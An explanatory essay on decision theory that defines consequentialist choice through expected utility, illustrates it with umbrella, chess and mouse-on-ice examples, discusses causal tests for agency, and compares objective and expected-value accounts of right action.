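# Choosing an action for its effects: what makes a decision rule consequentialist, and when a rule stops being one

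## What does it mean to choose an action for its consequences?

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, or ought to choose, among the actions open to them. An agent is anything that can weigh options and act, usually a person but sometimes a company or a computer program. Decision theorists and researchers in artificial intelligence call a choice consequentialist when the agent takes the action whose consequences, as the agent understands them, rank highest by some preference. The term describes the structure of the choice, not whether the preference is a decent one, so people who carefully plan a robbery are choosing for consequences just as much as people who plan a vaccination campaign.

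### An umbrella, with numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through a common teaching example in which a person about to go for a long walk wonders whether to bring an umbrella. There are two actions, taking it and leaving it, and two states, rain and no rain. A state is a way the world might be that the walker does not control. An outcome is what results from an action together with a state.

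| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

The figures at the top are credences, the probabilities the walker gives to each state. The figures in the cells are utilities, which represent the walker's preferences as numbers. The walker prefers a dry walk with free hands to a dry walk with an umbrella, and prefers both to a soaking.

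To score an action, the walker multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of getting it and adds up the results. Taking the umbrella scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. Leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. These sums are the expected utilities of the two actions, and the walker takes the umbrella because 5 is greater than 4. If the walker thought rain only 30% likely, leaving the umbrella would score 7 and taking it would still score 5, so the walker would leave it.

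The choice depends on how far apart the outcomes are in utility, as well as on their order. Suppose the utilities were 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free. The ranking is the same as before, but with the chance of rain still at 0.6, taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a way to measure these distances, going back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, by finding the gamble between the best and worst outcomes that the agent likes exactly as much as the middle one. In the first version, carrying an umbrella is as good as a gamble with an even chance of the best outcome. In the second, it is only as good as a gamble with a one-in-three chance. Leaving the umbrella at home gives a 0.4 chance of the best outcome, which is less than one half but more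 than one third, so the walker should take the umbrella in the first version and leave it in the second.

Utility is also different from money. crazy88's *Decision Theory FAQ* gives the example of someone with no savings who can have a million dollars for certain or a coin toss for three million. The coin toss is worth more dollars on average (1.5 million). But suppose the first million does more for this person than the next two together, so that one million has a utility of 1,000 and three million has a utility of 1,500. Then the certain million has the higher expected utility, 1,000 compared with 750 for the coin toss.

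### The formula, term by term

The whole procedure fits on one line:

a* = argmaxₐ Σₒ P(o if a) × U(o)

The chosen action, a*, is the action a with the largest total when the utility of each outcome o is multiplied by the probability of o if the agent does a, and the results are added up over all outcomes.

U(o) is the utility of an outcome, the 0, 5 or 10 in the table. P(o if a) is the agent's credence that the outcome will come about if it performs the action. The states do their work inside this term. On the method of the statistician Leonard Savage, the agent adds up the credences of all the states in which the action would lead to that outcome. Leaving the umbrella leads to a soaking in one state, rain, so the probability of getting wet is 0.6. Taking it leads to the same outcome in both states, so the probability of being dry but encumbered is 1. (The word "if" hides a dispute about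 whether an action must cause an outcome or may merely be evidence for it. For umbrellas the two readings agree.)

The sign Σ means a sum over outcomes. The argmax is the option with the highest score, here "take the umbrella", whereas the maximum is the score itself, here 5. If several options tie for the top score, the agent may take any of them.

### Misers and saints

Philosophers also use "consequentialism" for a family of moral theories, and the two senses are easily confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines the moral view as the claim that whether an act is right depends only on consequences. Its best-known form is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, which the entry divides into eleven claims, including that only pleasure and pain have value and that a benefit to one person matters as much as a similar benefit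 to anyone else. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, and philosophers disagree about which ones a theory must keep to count as consequentialist. Some require agent-neutrality, meaning that the value of an outcome must not depend on whose point of view one takes. Others drop that condition, which allows egoism to count. On the broadest definition, even the absurd theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas is consequentialist, because it makes rightness depend only on consequences.

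All of these are claims about what makes an act right. The formula contains no such claim, because U stands for whatever the agent prefers. Suppose a stranger asks to borrow the walker's umbrella, the chance of rain is 0.6, and the chance that the stranger will return the umbrella is 0.5. A miser who cares only about possessions, and counts a lost umbrella as −10, scores lending at −5 and refusing at 0, so he refuses. A saint who cares only about the stranger, and counts a dry stranger as 10 and a wet one as 0, scores lending at 10 and refusing at 4, so he lends. Both use the same probabilities and follow the formula exactly.

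Decision theorists mostly say explicitly that their theory does not dictate an agent's ends. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, describes a common reading of the theory as an account of taking suitable means to one's ends, "whatever those ends may be". She also gives a reason not to define utility as pleasure, because if rationality meant maximising one's own expected pleasure, nobody could rationally make themselves worse off to help another person. Arbital's *Expected utility agent*, a page from an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI alignment, lists "selfishness, altruism, or paperclips" as things a utility function might reflect.

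Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, makes the same division in economics, splitting the choice of a public policy into what counts as social welfare, which actions are feasible, and what is known about the welfare consequences of each. These correspond roughly to U, the set of actions that argmax runs over, and P. What counts as welfare depends on values, while knowledge of the consequences comes from science. A doctor choosing between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively needs to know the odds of illness and of side effects, and also needs some view of how bad each would be.

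A person can also believe the moral theory but seldom choose by the formula, like a convinced utilitarian who acts mostly out of habit.

### Three requirements that can come apart

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, gives the fullest statement of the structural sense outside academic decision theory in Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*. He describes means-end reasoning, in which an agent does X because it predicts that X will lead to Y and it prefers Y to the alternatives. For example, people go to the airport so they can be in Oxford later, not because they like airports. According to a summary of the page on Arbital, the agent has to predict the outcomes of different actions, rank those outcomes, search for actions that it predicts will lead to high-ranking ones, and output those actions.

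Set beside the formula, the account brings out three requirements.

Value attaches only to outcomes. U takes an outcome and nothing else, so two actions that offer the same chances of the same outcomes get the same score, however different they are to perform. The walker's dislike of umbrellas enters as a feature of the outcome "dry but encumbered". Now take an agent that forecasts carefully and picks the top score, but first subtracts points from any action that is a lie, whatever comes of it. That agent breaks this requirement and meets the others. (One could try to rescue it by writing the lie into the outcome, and how much an outcome may include is itself in dispute.)

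P(o if a) is the agent's own estimate of how likely outcome o is if it takes action a, and when that estimate changes, the choice can change too. One rule that largely ignores these estimates is maximin, which crazy88's FAQ also covers. A maximin agent chooses the action whose worst possible outcome is best. It considers only outcomes and always takes the option that ranks highest by that measure. But a maximin walker compares the 5 for a dry, encumbered walk with the 0 for a soaking and takes the umbrella whether the chance of rain is 60% or one in a million. The walker's beliefs about what each action leads to affect the choice only through which outcomes are possible. This can lead to silly choices, such as taking a certain $1.01 over a gamble that pays either $1 or $10,001.01.

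The formula requires the agent to take the best option. Suppose a walker accepts the first plan that scores at least 3. If the walker first considers leaving the umbrella, which scores 4, they choose that plan even though another scores 5. The choice fits the formula in every other respect.

Authors differ on how much of this they require. In moral philosophy, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats maximising as one optional claim among the eleven, so a theory that requires only satisfactory consequences can still be called consequentialist. Yudkowsky's summary speaks of "high-ranking" futures rather than the highest, though the main text adds that a coherent agent with uncertain forecasts needs a utility function and not just a ranking. An entry on the forum LessWrong mentions the argument that people can judge actions by their consequences without obeying the axioms of John von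 Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the consistency conditions on preferences that a utility function needs. The economist Peter Hammond used the term more strictly, in axioms that govern whole decision trees. The dependence on forecasts seems the hardest of the three requirements to give up, since Yudkowsky's agent does X *because* of where X leads, and it can't do that without a forecast.

### The chess program

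Yudkowsky's clear example of a consequentialist is a chess program that searches far ahead through its own moves and the opponent's replies. It deals only with a chessboard, but it selects moves there by their expected results.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to score every legal move in millions of positions by its chance of winning, and defined the best move as the one with the highest score (the argmax). Stockfish measures advantage in hundredths of a pawn, which the researchers converted to chances of winning, so that a one-pawn advantage is about a 59% chance. If a win has a utility of 1 and any other result has a utility of 0, a move's chance of winning is its expected utility, and choosing the highest-scoring move maximizes expected utility.

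All three requirements hold here. Losing a queen counts against a move only so far as it lowers the chance of winning, and in a good sacrifice, losing it raises that chance. If deeper search turns up a refutation, the move's score drops and another move ranks first. The best move is the one with the highest score. Ties also behave as the formula implies. Ruoss and colleagues set every forced checkmate at 100%, so a mate in two and a mate in nine scored the same, and they chose between such moves arbitrarily.

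The same experiment shows why choosing good moves is not enough to make a network consequentialist. Ruoss and colleagues trained neural networks on Stockfish's annotations in several ways. One kind of network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate. Another estimates which move Stockfish would pick and plays the likeliest. Both take an argmax, but the first maximizes the estimated value of a consequence, while the second maximizes the estimated probability of matching Stockfish. On any board where both networks predict well, they play the same move, so an observer with only the game record could not tell them apart. Weak play does not reveal the difference either, since the largest win-estimating network reached grandmaster level in fast online games against humans without explicit search.

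A system can also do most of the computation and then fail to act on it. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero contains a network with two outputs, one that proposes moves and one that predicts the result of the game. Cruz (2025) found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the move-proposing part can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move ranked first in a middle layer of the network but not in the final output. In 97% of these puzzles, the network's result predictor rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move the network proposed. In about two-thirds of them, the replacement was a quiet move, neither a check nor a capture. When the researchers steered the network away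 from its learned bias toward safe play, it recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. The missing step was output, the last item on Yudkowsky's list. This finding concerns the network on its own, since in normal play Leela also uses a search that can correct the network's choice.

A person can choose the action with the highest expected utility without calculating it. Thoma imagines deciding whether to spend a year on a boat that has a 50% chance of being seaworthy. The year is worth 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it isn't, while staying at home is worth 100, so going has an expected utility of 110 and is the better choice. Someone who moves aboard on a whim still makes that choice. Thoma therefore distinguishes between using the theory to judge actions and using it to deliberate. Their choice can meet the theory's standard even though they didn't use the theory to make it. Thoma adds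 that if people are bad at working out expected utilities, they may do better with simpler rules of thumb.

How much this difference matters depends on what utility is. Some theorists, whom Thoma calls realists, treat it as a real psychological quantity such as strength of desire, so for them there is a fact about whether an agent weighed its options or got lucky. Constructivists treat utility as a convenient way to represent preferences that meet certain axioms. If preferences are only dispositions to choose, then maximising expected utility is just choosing consistently, and the sailor who calculates is the same case as the sailor who follows consistent whims. This view works for predicting what people buy, but it leaves out how the agent arrives at the choice, which is what the structural sense of "consequentialist" concerns. A reader's comment on the Arbital page notes that any rational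 agent "can be viewed as" a maximiser of expected utility but need not contain anything that resembles one.

Yudkowsky calls systems "pseudoconsequentialist" if they behave in some ways as if they pursued ends but make no explicit forecasts. Habit is an everyday example. A walker who takes an umbrella every day makes the same choice as the walker in the table whenever rain is more likely than not, and may do so for a whole wet autumn. On the first morning with a good forecast, only the habitual walker takes an umbrella.

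## Why must the choice depend on what the agent knows about its effects?

A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe as well as a plumber's plug. A firm that has studied its customers can set the most profitable price. Both results are optimal, and the results alone don't show which of them came from a choice. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) distinguish the two by considering what would happen if the world worked differently. If customers cared more about price, and the firm found this out, it would probably charge something else. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size and water would run past it.

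They therefore define agents as systems that "would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different ...". A policy is a plan for what to do in each situation that might come up. The walker who takes an umbrella every day has a policy too, but no news about the weather changes it.

Although the definition is about agents, it works as a test for consequentialist choice. Roman Leventov, commenting on *Discovering agents*, a forum post that summarises the paper, suggested using the word "consequentialist" instead of "agent", because most readers already have their own idea of what an agent is. The test is whether P(o if a) in the formula influences what the agent does. If nothing an agent could learn about its effects would change its choice, then P(o if a) has no influence on that choice, however good the results are.

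This is why the definition refers to what a system would do, not only what it has done. Kenton and colleagues contrast it with an earlier proposal by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, who treat a system as an agent if naming its goal gives a much shorter description of its behaviour. That proposal is based only on actual behaviour, so it may count the rock as an agent. It is also hard to apply to very simple choices, since a description like "goes left" is already about as short as possible.

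### The mouse on the ice

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can choose to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The right-hand square contains cheese with probability 0.9, and the left-hand square contains cheese with probability 0.1. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of 0, so the expected utility of a choice is the probability of getting the cheese.

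If the mouse chooses to go right, it can find the cheese in two ways. It can go right as intended when the cheese is there (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675), or slip to the left when the cheese is on the left (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). Its total chance of success is 0.70. If it chooses to go left, its chance is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30, so it should choose to go right.

If the probability that the cheese is on the right falls from 0.9 to 0.1, left becomes the better choice. Left also becomes better if, instead, the ice gets so bad that the mouse's probability of ending up on the side it chose falls from 0.75 to 0.25. If both happen, right is better again, because the cheese is probably on the left and the mouse is more likely to get there by setting off to the right.

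| | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 70% | 30% |
| Cheese usually on the left | 30% | 70% |
| Ice usually reverses the mouse | 30% | 70% |
| Both changes | 70% | 30% |

If p is the chance that the mouse goes where it chose and q is the chance that the cheese is on the right, then choosing right beats choosing left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1). Right is therefore the better choice when p and q are both above one half or both below it. If either is exactly one half, the two choices are equally good. Not every change in p or q should change the choice. If q drops from 0.9 to 0.6, choosing right still gets the cheese 55% of the time, so a mouse that keeps choosing right has not failed the test.

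Changing the ice as well as the cheese guards against a false pass. A mouse might learn which side the cheese is usually on but not what its own steps do, and so always walk towards that side. When the cheese moves, this mouse changes direction, as it should. But when the ice reverses its steps, it still walks towards the cheese and gets it only 30% of the time.

### Changes the mouse can know about

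The test fails if the experimenter moves the cheese in secret. Suppose a mouse has settled on going right, and for one round the cheese is usually on the left. The mouse will go right whether it weighs its chances or acts out of habit, so the experimenter can't tell which it is doing. Either way, it will usually miss the cheese.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) formally distinguishes two kinds of intervention among agents. An intervention is a change made to one part of a system from outside to see what else changes. A *pre-policy* intervention happens before the agents settle on their policies, and they know about it, so they can plan around it. A *post-policy* intervention happens afterwards, when the agents can no longer adapt, even if the change has made their policies bad ones. Only pre-policy interventions can test whether an agent chooses actions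 for their consequences, because only they let the agent use what it knows.

An experimenter cannot tell a mouse about a change, so Kenton and colleagues imagine running the same round many times. If the experimenter moves the cheese in every round, the mouse can learn from earlier rounds, and its settled behaviour shows how it responds to a change it knows about. If the experimenter moves the cheese in only one round, after the mouse's behaviour has settled, the intervention is post-policy. Leventov objects that this assumes policies change slowly. A person can abandon a plan after a single surprise, and other people can foresee that and take it into account.

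When there are several agents, it also matters which of them know about a change. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) uses an example from the economist Michael Spence, in which a worker decides whether to go to university and a firm decides whether to hire. The firm can see the worker's education but not whether the worker is lazy. Suppose the government makes studying cheaper and only the workers hear about it. The workers can change their plans, while the firm goes on applying its old hiring rule to a different set of graduates. An observer who didn't consider whether the firm knew about the change might wrongly conclude that the firm never adapts. Earlier work covered only changes that all agents know about or that none do, and the paper extends the theory to changes that only some know about.

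Other definitions include the agent's knowledge. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) describes agents as systems that would adapt if they were *aware* that their decisions had different effects, and requires that they can represent how actions relate to outcomes. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) similarly defines intention so that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. This excludes effects the agent could not have foreseen.

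### Finding the decision and the goal by experiment

In the mouse example, we know from the start that the mouse is choosing and that it wants the cheese. Kenton and colleagues want to work this out from experiments. They begin with three variables: the direction the mouse chooses, the square it ends up in, and whether it gets the cheese. Each variable has a mechanism that determines how it depends on earlier variables. The mechanisms here are the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice, and the usual location of the cheese.

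The experimenter holds everything fixed except two things, varies one of them, and sees whether the other responds. If it does, an arrow goes from the first to the second. Moving the cheese changes the mouse's policy, and so does changing the ice, so there are arrows from both mechanisms to the policy. These arrows run against the order of events, because the location of the cheese shapes the mouse's choice of direction even though the mouse reaches the cheese after choosing.

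Next, the experimenter separates the mouse's goals from the means to them by cutting links in the chain and letting the mouse know. If the mouse now has the same chance of getting cheese wherever it ends up, it will stop adapting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. Getting the cheese leads to nothing further in the model, so there is no later link to cut, and it counts as a goal.

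The experimenter must also check that the mouse adapts for the sake of that goal. If its choice of direction no longer affects where it ends up, a mouse that chooses in order to get cheese has no reason to care where the cheese is. If it still turns towards the cheese, perhaps because the smell draws it, it was not turning in order to get the cheese. When the mouse passes both checks, the method labels its direction a decision and getting the cheese a utility. In larger systems, the method assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent when these arrows connect them.

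Kenton and colleagues prove that the method finds the right decisions and utilities, but the proof needs five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities form a connected group, separate from those of other agents.
- Every agent responds to every change with the best policy open to it.
- An agent breaks ties in the same way every time, so that it never switches policy for no reason.
- Nothing except a decision adapts for the sake of its effects.
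- The experimenter can set each mechanism to whatever is needed.

The theorem assumes perfect choice, which makes it weaker than it may sound. If a system consists of ideal decision-makers, the experiments will show where they are, but something the method labels a decision need not come from an ideal decision-maker. Under looser conditions, the method still finds real decisions but may also mislabel other things as decisions.

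The paper also describes cases where the assumption about separate groups fails. If a person and a robot share a goal, the method treats them as one agent. It also misses an agent whose action affects its own payoff only through another agent's response to its policy.

Even so, the method can catch mistakes that are easy to make on paper. Tom Everitt and colleagues had proposed a content recommender that maximises *predicted* clicks, using a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would have no incentive to push people towards more extreme views. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the designers built this model from the clicks of past users, then people who reacted differently to recommendations would have produced different data, and so a different model and policy. On that reading, the recommender does adapt to how its recommendations change people's minds, and the argument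 that it is safe fails.

### Robots, thermostats and spiders

A good test case is the robot in Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*. It rolls forward, sweeps its camera around, and fires a laser at anything that looks blue enough. People watching it would say it was trying to reduce the amount of blue in the world. But in a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram, the robot ignores the projector and fires at the hologram, to no effect, and it does the same every time it enters the room. With a colour-inverting lens over its camera, it shoots yellow things instead.

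Alexander also gives the robot a side module with human-level intelligence and teaches it how hologram projectors work. The robot still fires at the hologram, because the program that controls the laser makes no use of what the module knows. So it isn't enough for the knowledge to be somewhere in the system. It has to affect the choice. Alexander calls the robot a "behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", and says that the goal of reducing blue belonged to the people who built it. (Vladimir Nesov, in a comment, makes a related point: what would make the robot a consequentialist is for the way the future depends on its decisions to control those decisions.)

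A thermostat responds to the temperature but not to what its own signal does to the temperature, so Kenton and colleagues say that it is not an agent. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would keep the heater running as the temperature fell, making the room even colder.

Kenton and colleagues reach the same verdict about most policies produced by reinforcement learning, which trains programs by rewarding them for good results. Once training ends and the policy is frozen, it will not adapt to a change in what its actions do, but the training process would, since training in a different environment would produce a different policy. *The blue-minimising robot and model splintering*, a reply to Alexander, suggests that if the robot had learned its behaviour from rewards for blasting blue objects, it would look like a badly designed utility maximiser. On Kenton and colleagues'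 definition, the finished robot still fails, but the training process passes, because training in a room full of holograms, where shooting earned no reward, would have produced a different robot.

Freezing a program does not always freeze its behaviour, though. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, point out that people can teach language models some things in the prompt. A frozen model told that the heater now cools the room might well start switching it off when the room is cold. To decide whether a system adapts, it seems better to ask whether it changes how it runs the heater when it learns what the heater does than whether its policy changes. If "policy" means the complete mapping from everything the model could read to everything it could do, the frozen model's policy stays the same. But by that standard people would never adapt either, since one could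 describe all of a person's possible reactions to news as a single fixed policy.

Natural selection is a harder case. Arbital includes it among the pseudoconsequentialist systems, which make no explicit forecasts. Nothing in the process predicted that a spider's web would catch prey. Spiders whose webs had caught prey left more offspring, so it is still roughly true that spiders weave webs because the webs will catch prey. This process works well as long as the future resembles the past. Birth control has made sex less likely to lead to children, but people still carry the genes that selection favoured before that change.

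Natural selection does respond over many generations, so it can pass a slow version of the test without forecasting anything. The mouse can too, if it merely repeats whatever got it cheese before. MacDermott and colleagues borrow a scale from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguishes creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. A species may grow warmer fur over thousands of years, while a person who notices the cold puts on a coat. The researchers suggest measuring how fast and how well a system adapts.

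How quickly an agent adapts helps to show whether it predicts the effects of its actions or only repeats what has worked. An agent that predicts can set off in the right direction at the first attempt once it hears that the ice reverses every step, while one that only repeats what has worked must go hungry a few times first. For a choice to be consequentialist in the sense of the formula, the agent has to adapt through its estimate of what will happen, before the new results reward or punish it.

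Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt showed mathematically in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its world, as *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) reports. In a simple setting, an agent could instead use a lookup table with an action already written down for every situation. The mouse would need only four lines to cover every case above. In any complex setting, according to the paper, the table would be too large to be feasible. Adapting well to many different changes is therefore good evidence that a system contains something like P(o if a), while adapting to only a few is much weaker evidence.

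### The thermostat and its designer

Kenton and colleagues add that a thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. They admit that including the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

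There are good reasons to accept this: it fits Alexander's view that the goal of reducing blue belonged to the robot's makers, and it explains when such systems break down. They do so in situations that the designers or the selection process had not dealt with, such as the hologram, the rewired heater and birth control. In a published conversation with Alexander, Yudkowsky says much the same about GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. He compares it to a blender, which can be very good at blending apples without having that as a goal. He would think differently about a blender that spat out oranges, got itself off the counter and found apples in one house after another. He says that GPT-2 very probably doesn't search for routes to an end in that way, but that the training process that produced it is "sort of consequentialist".

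Almost anything passes the test if its maker can be counted as part of the system. Suppose a plumber searched through a heap of stones for one that fitted a pipe. The plumber would have picked a larger stone for a wider pipe, so the plumber and the stone together count as an agent. Leventov similarly objects that most people think of agents as physical things and will find "a system with its creation process" a very strange one. Another commenter asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. One of the paper's authors replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution. That reply is consistent, but it uses "decision" much more broadly than usual.

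The verdict also depends on which variables the modeller includes. In the paper's example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The blueprint determines how someone builds the thermometer, and so whether its readings are correct. If the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. If it omits the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if it omits the readings instead, the goal is to get a certain kind of thermometer. Kenton and colleagues find all three descriptions reasonable.

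Where one draws the boundary of the agent also matters inside a machine. In an "actor-critic" program, the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. If the effects of the actions change but the critic's predictions don't, the actor carries on as before. The critic is the part that adapts to the change. But if we treat the two as a single system, that system adapts its actions to get more reward.

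In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether something is an agent depends on how we choose its boundary, which variables count as causes, what counts as a meaningful goal and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They consider these choices arbitrary. For example, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could be said to have that as its goal. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

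The argument shows that "is a thermostat an agent?" is an incomplete question, but "arbitrary" is too strong. Suppose someone asks whether this thermostat will cope with the new heater if nobody replaces the thermostat. That question already specifies the boundary and the kind of change that matters, and the answer is no. Someone who wants to know what next year's thermostats will be like needs to ask about the designers, who will probably cope very well. These answers don't conflict, because they are about different things. Giving two answers to the same question would be a serious problem for the definition.

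A claim about a decision rule concerns the system that picks the action at the time of acting. The author who answered the question about reflexes suggests a similar idea, "proper agents", which are agents in themselves and don't just inherit their agency from the process that made them. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. An ant probably wouldn't quite qualify, and the thermostat, the rock and the blue-minimising robot do not.

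This still leaves systems that forecast but can't learn. In a comment on Alexander's post, Wei Dai imagines a robot that behaves exactly like the original robot but chooses by consequences. It models the world as a grid of coloured cells, always predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and prefers fewer blue cells. No number of failures can change its prediction, so it will fire at the hologram forever and respond to the world no better than the original robot does.

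Chess programs are in much the same position. If tournament organisers announced that knights could no longer jump over other pieces, human players would change their plans at once. A chess program would still include those jumps in its calculations. But if a programmer changed the rule in its code, its search would immediately start to favour different moves, whereas changing the robot's beliefs about holograms did not change its aim.

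## Do the actual consequences count, or the ones the agent expects?

An agent that chooses an action for its consequences has to rely on its own estimate of them, which may be wrong. The action that looks best beforehand may therefore not be the one that would turn out best, and philosophers disagree about which of the two is right. In 1991 Frank Jackson published a case in which the two actions differ.

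Jill, a doctor, can give her patient John one of three drugs for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint but not cure it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it and the other will kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives a cure a utility of 100, partial relief 90 and death −100.

| | B is the cure (0.5) | C is the cure (0.5) | Expected utility |
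|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Drug B | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Drug C | −100 | 100 | 0 |

Drug A has by far the highest expected utility, yet Jill is certain that it is not the best drug for John. B and C each have an even chance of being the best, so if she chose the drug most likely to be best, she would pick one of them, which would be a mistake. She would have to be more than 95% sure that B was the cure for B to have a higher expected utility than A.

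Nearly everyone agrees that Jill should prescribe A, at least in some sense of "should". On the *objective* reading, though, the right action is the one that would in fact have the best results, so if B is the cure, Jill should prescribe B. On the *subjective* reading, the right action is the one with the highest expected utility, calculated from the agent's own credences. The *knowledge-based* reading also uses expected utility, but the probabilities have to fit what the agent knows.

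### The case for actual results

Some philosophers accept the objective verdict. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, cites Fred Feldman, who considers a case like Jill's and insists that the right treatment is the one that would actually be best. People sometimes talk this way too. If Jill later discovers that a patient's blood type determines which drug cures, she may well say that she should have prescribed B.

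Graham (2021), in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, tentatively defends the objective reading. Mason discusses an earlier argument of Graham's, in which someone has promised to turn on a light at 6 p.m. It is now 6 p.m., but all their evidence suggests that it isn't. A friend who knows the time tells them they are obliged to turn on the light. What the friend says seems true, so the obligation can't depend on the promiser's evidence.

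Mason replies that the friend is really reporting what the friend's own evidence shows. If a reliable colleague told Jill she should prescribe B, she would ask how the colleague knew, rather than reply that this was false on her evidence. Once she had the answer, her own expected utilities would favour B too.

Judging actions by their actual results rewards luck. Mason describes a driver who could speed through a junction at night to get home and send an email that might save many people a lot of money. If no other car is coming, speeding has the better results, but the driver could not have known that the road was clear. Bad luck causes the same problem. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) gives the example of someone who saves a drowning infant who grows up to be the next Hitler, and calls it clearly counterintuitive to say the rescue was wrong.

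Jackson's own objection was that the best results cannot guide an agent who doesn't know what they are. He wanted ethics to include "a story from the inside". Mason thinks this argument is weaker than it looks, because most rival theories also give advice that some people can't follow. She argues instead that Jill must prescribe A because she must not take a large risk of killing John, so risk is already part of what makes an action right. Whether Jill chose rightly depends on what she could know, even though how good the outcome is does not.

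### What would have happened at the pub

Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, raises a different problem for the objective reading. Suppose someone can either help an old lady across the street or go to the pub, and helps the old lady. The trip to the pub never happens, so it has no consequences. Only helping her has any, so its consequences are trivially both the best and the worst. To compare the two actions, "best consequences" has to mean the best of the consequences that each *would* have if the person performed it.

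Hájek doubts that there are facts about what would have happened, at least in the long run. If the world contains real chance, it seems absurd to insist that the next coin toss after the trip to the pub would have come up heads rather than tails. Such differences don't fade away either. A slight delay can change which child a couple conceives, and therefore all of that child's descendants.

Suppose instead that the laws of nature leave nothing to chance. "Going to the pub" still covers arriving at one millisecond or the next, and the next century might go very differently depending on which it is. Even someone who knew which millisecond was the good one couldn't time their arrival that precisely. Hájek calls this problem clumsiness. The future also depends on the whole state of the world, and the exact moment of arrival is only a tiny part of that.

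Some philosophers reply that there is always a fact about what would have followed, even if nobody can know it. They point out that "this coin will land heads" can be true now even though the toss is a matter of chance. Hájek answers that anyone can check this prediction by waiting for the toss, but nothing ever settles how an untossed coin would have landed.

None of this matters much in Jill's case, since if B is the cure, it is common sense that giving it to John would cure him. (Hájek thinks even most claims of this modest sort are false, but he admits that his view is unusual.) But chance can also cause trouble in the short run. Hájek imagines a psychopath who considers wiring a doomsday device to a fair coin. It isn't true that billions of people would die if he did it, because the coin might land the other way. A standard based only on what *would* happen therefore can't count those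 deaths against him.

His remedy is to weight each possible outcome by its probability given the action, as the formula does. The probability of a good evening given a trip to the pub can exist even if nobody goes, and arriving a millisecond earlier or later hardly changes it. He offers one version that uses objective chances and another that uses credences.

Objective chances don't seem to help Jill, however. The chemistry of the drugs has already settled which one cures, so its chance of curing John is close to 1 whether she knows it or not. Fassio and Gao's *Do We Really Need a Knowledge-Based Decision Theory?* gives a similar example. If there is a high objective chance of rain, but every forecast a walker has seen predicts a dry day, carrying an umbrella seems irrational. So the P in the formula has to depend on something like the agent's beliefs or evidence.

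### Typhoons and other remote effects

Even an agent that uses probabilities may have no idea how its actions will affect the distant future. Philosophers call this cluelessness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of picking up a pen with the left hand or the right. One choice might lead, through a long chain of small disturbances, to more typhoons over the next thousand years.

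Jill is uncertain and still knows what to do, so uncertainty alone isn't the problem. The philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that the pen is also a simple case. The evidence about typhoons is the same for both hands, so the agent can treat each hand as equally likely to cause more typhoons and ignore the matter. James Lenman, who developed the objection from cluelessness, doubts that a lack of evidence justifies equal probabilities. Greaves worries more about "complex" cases, where there is different evidence on each side and no clear way to weigh it.

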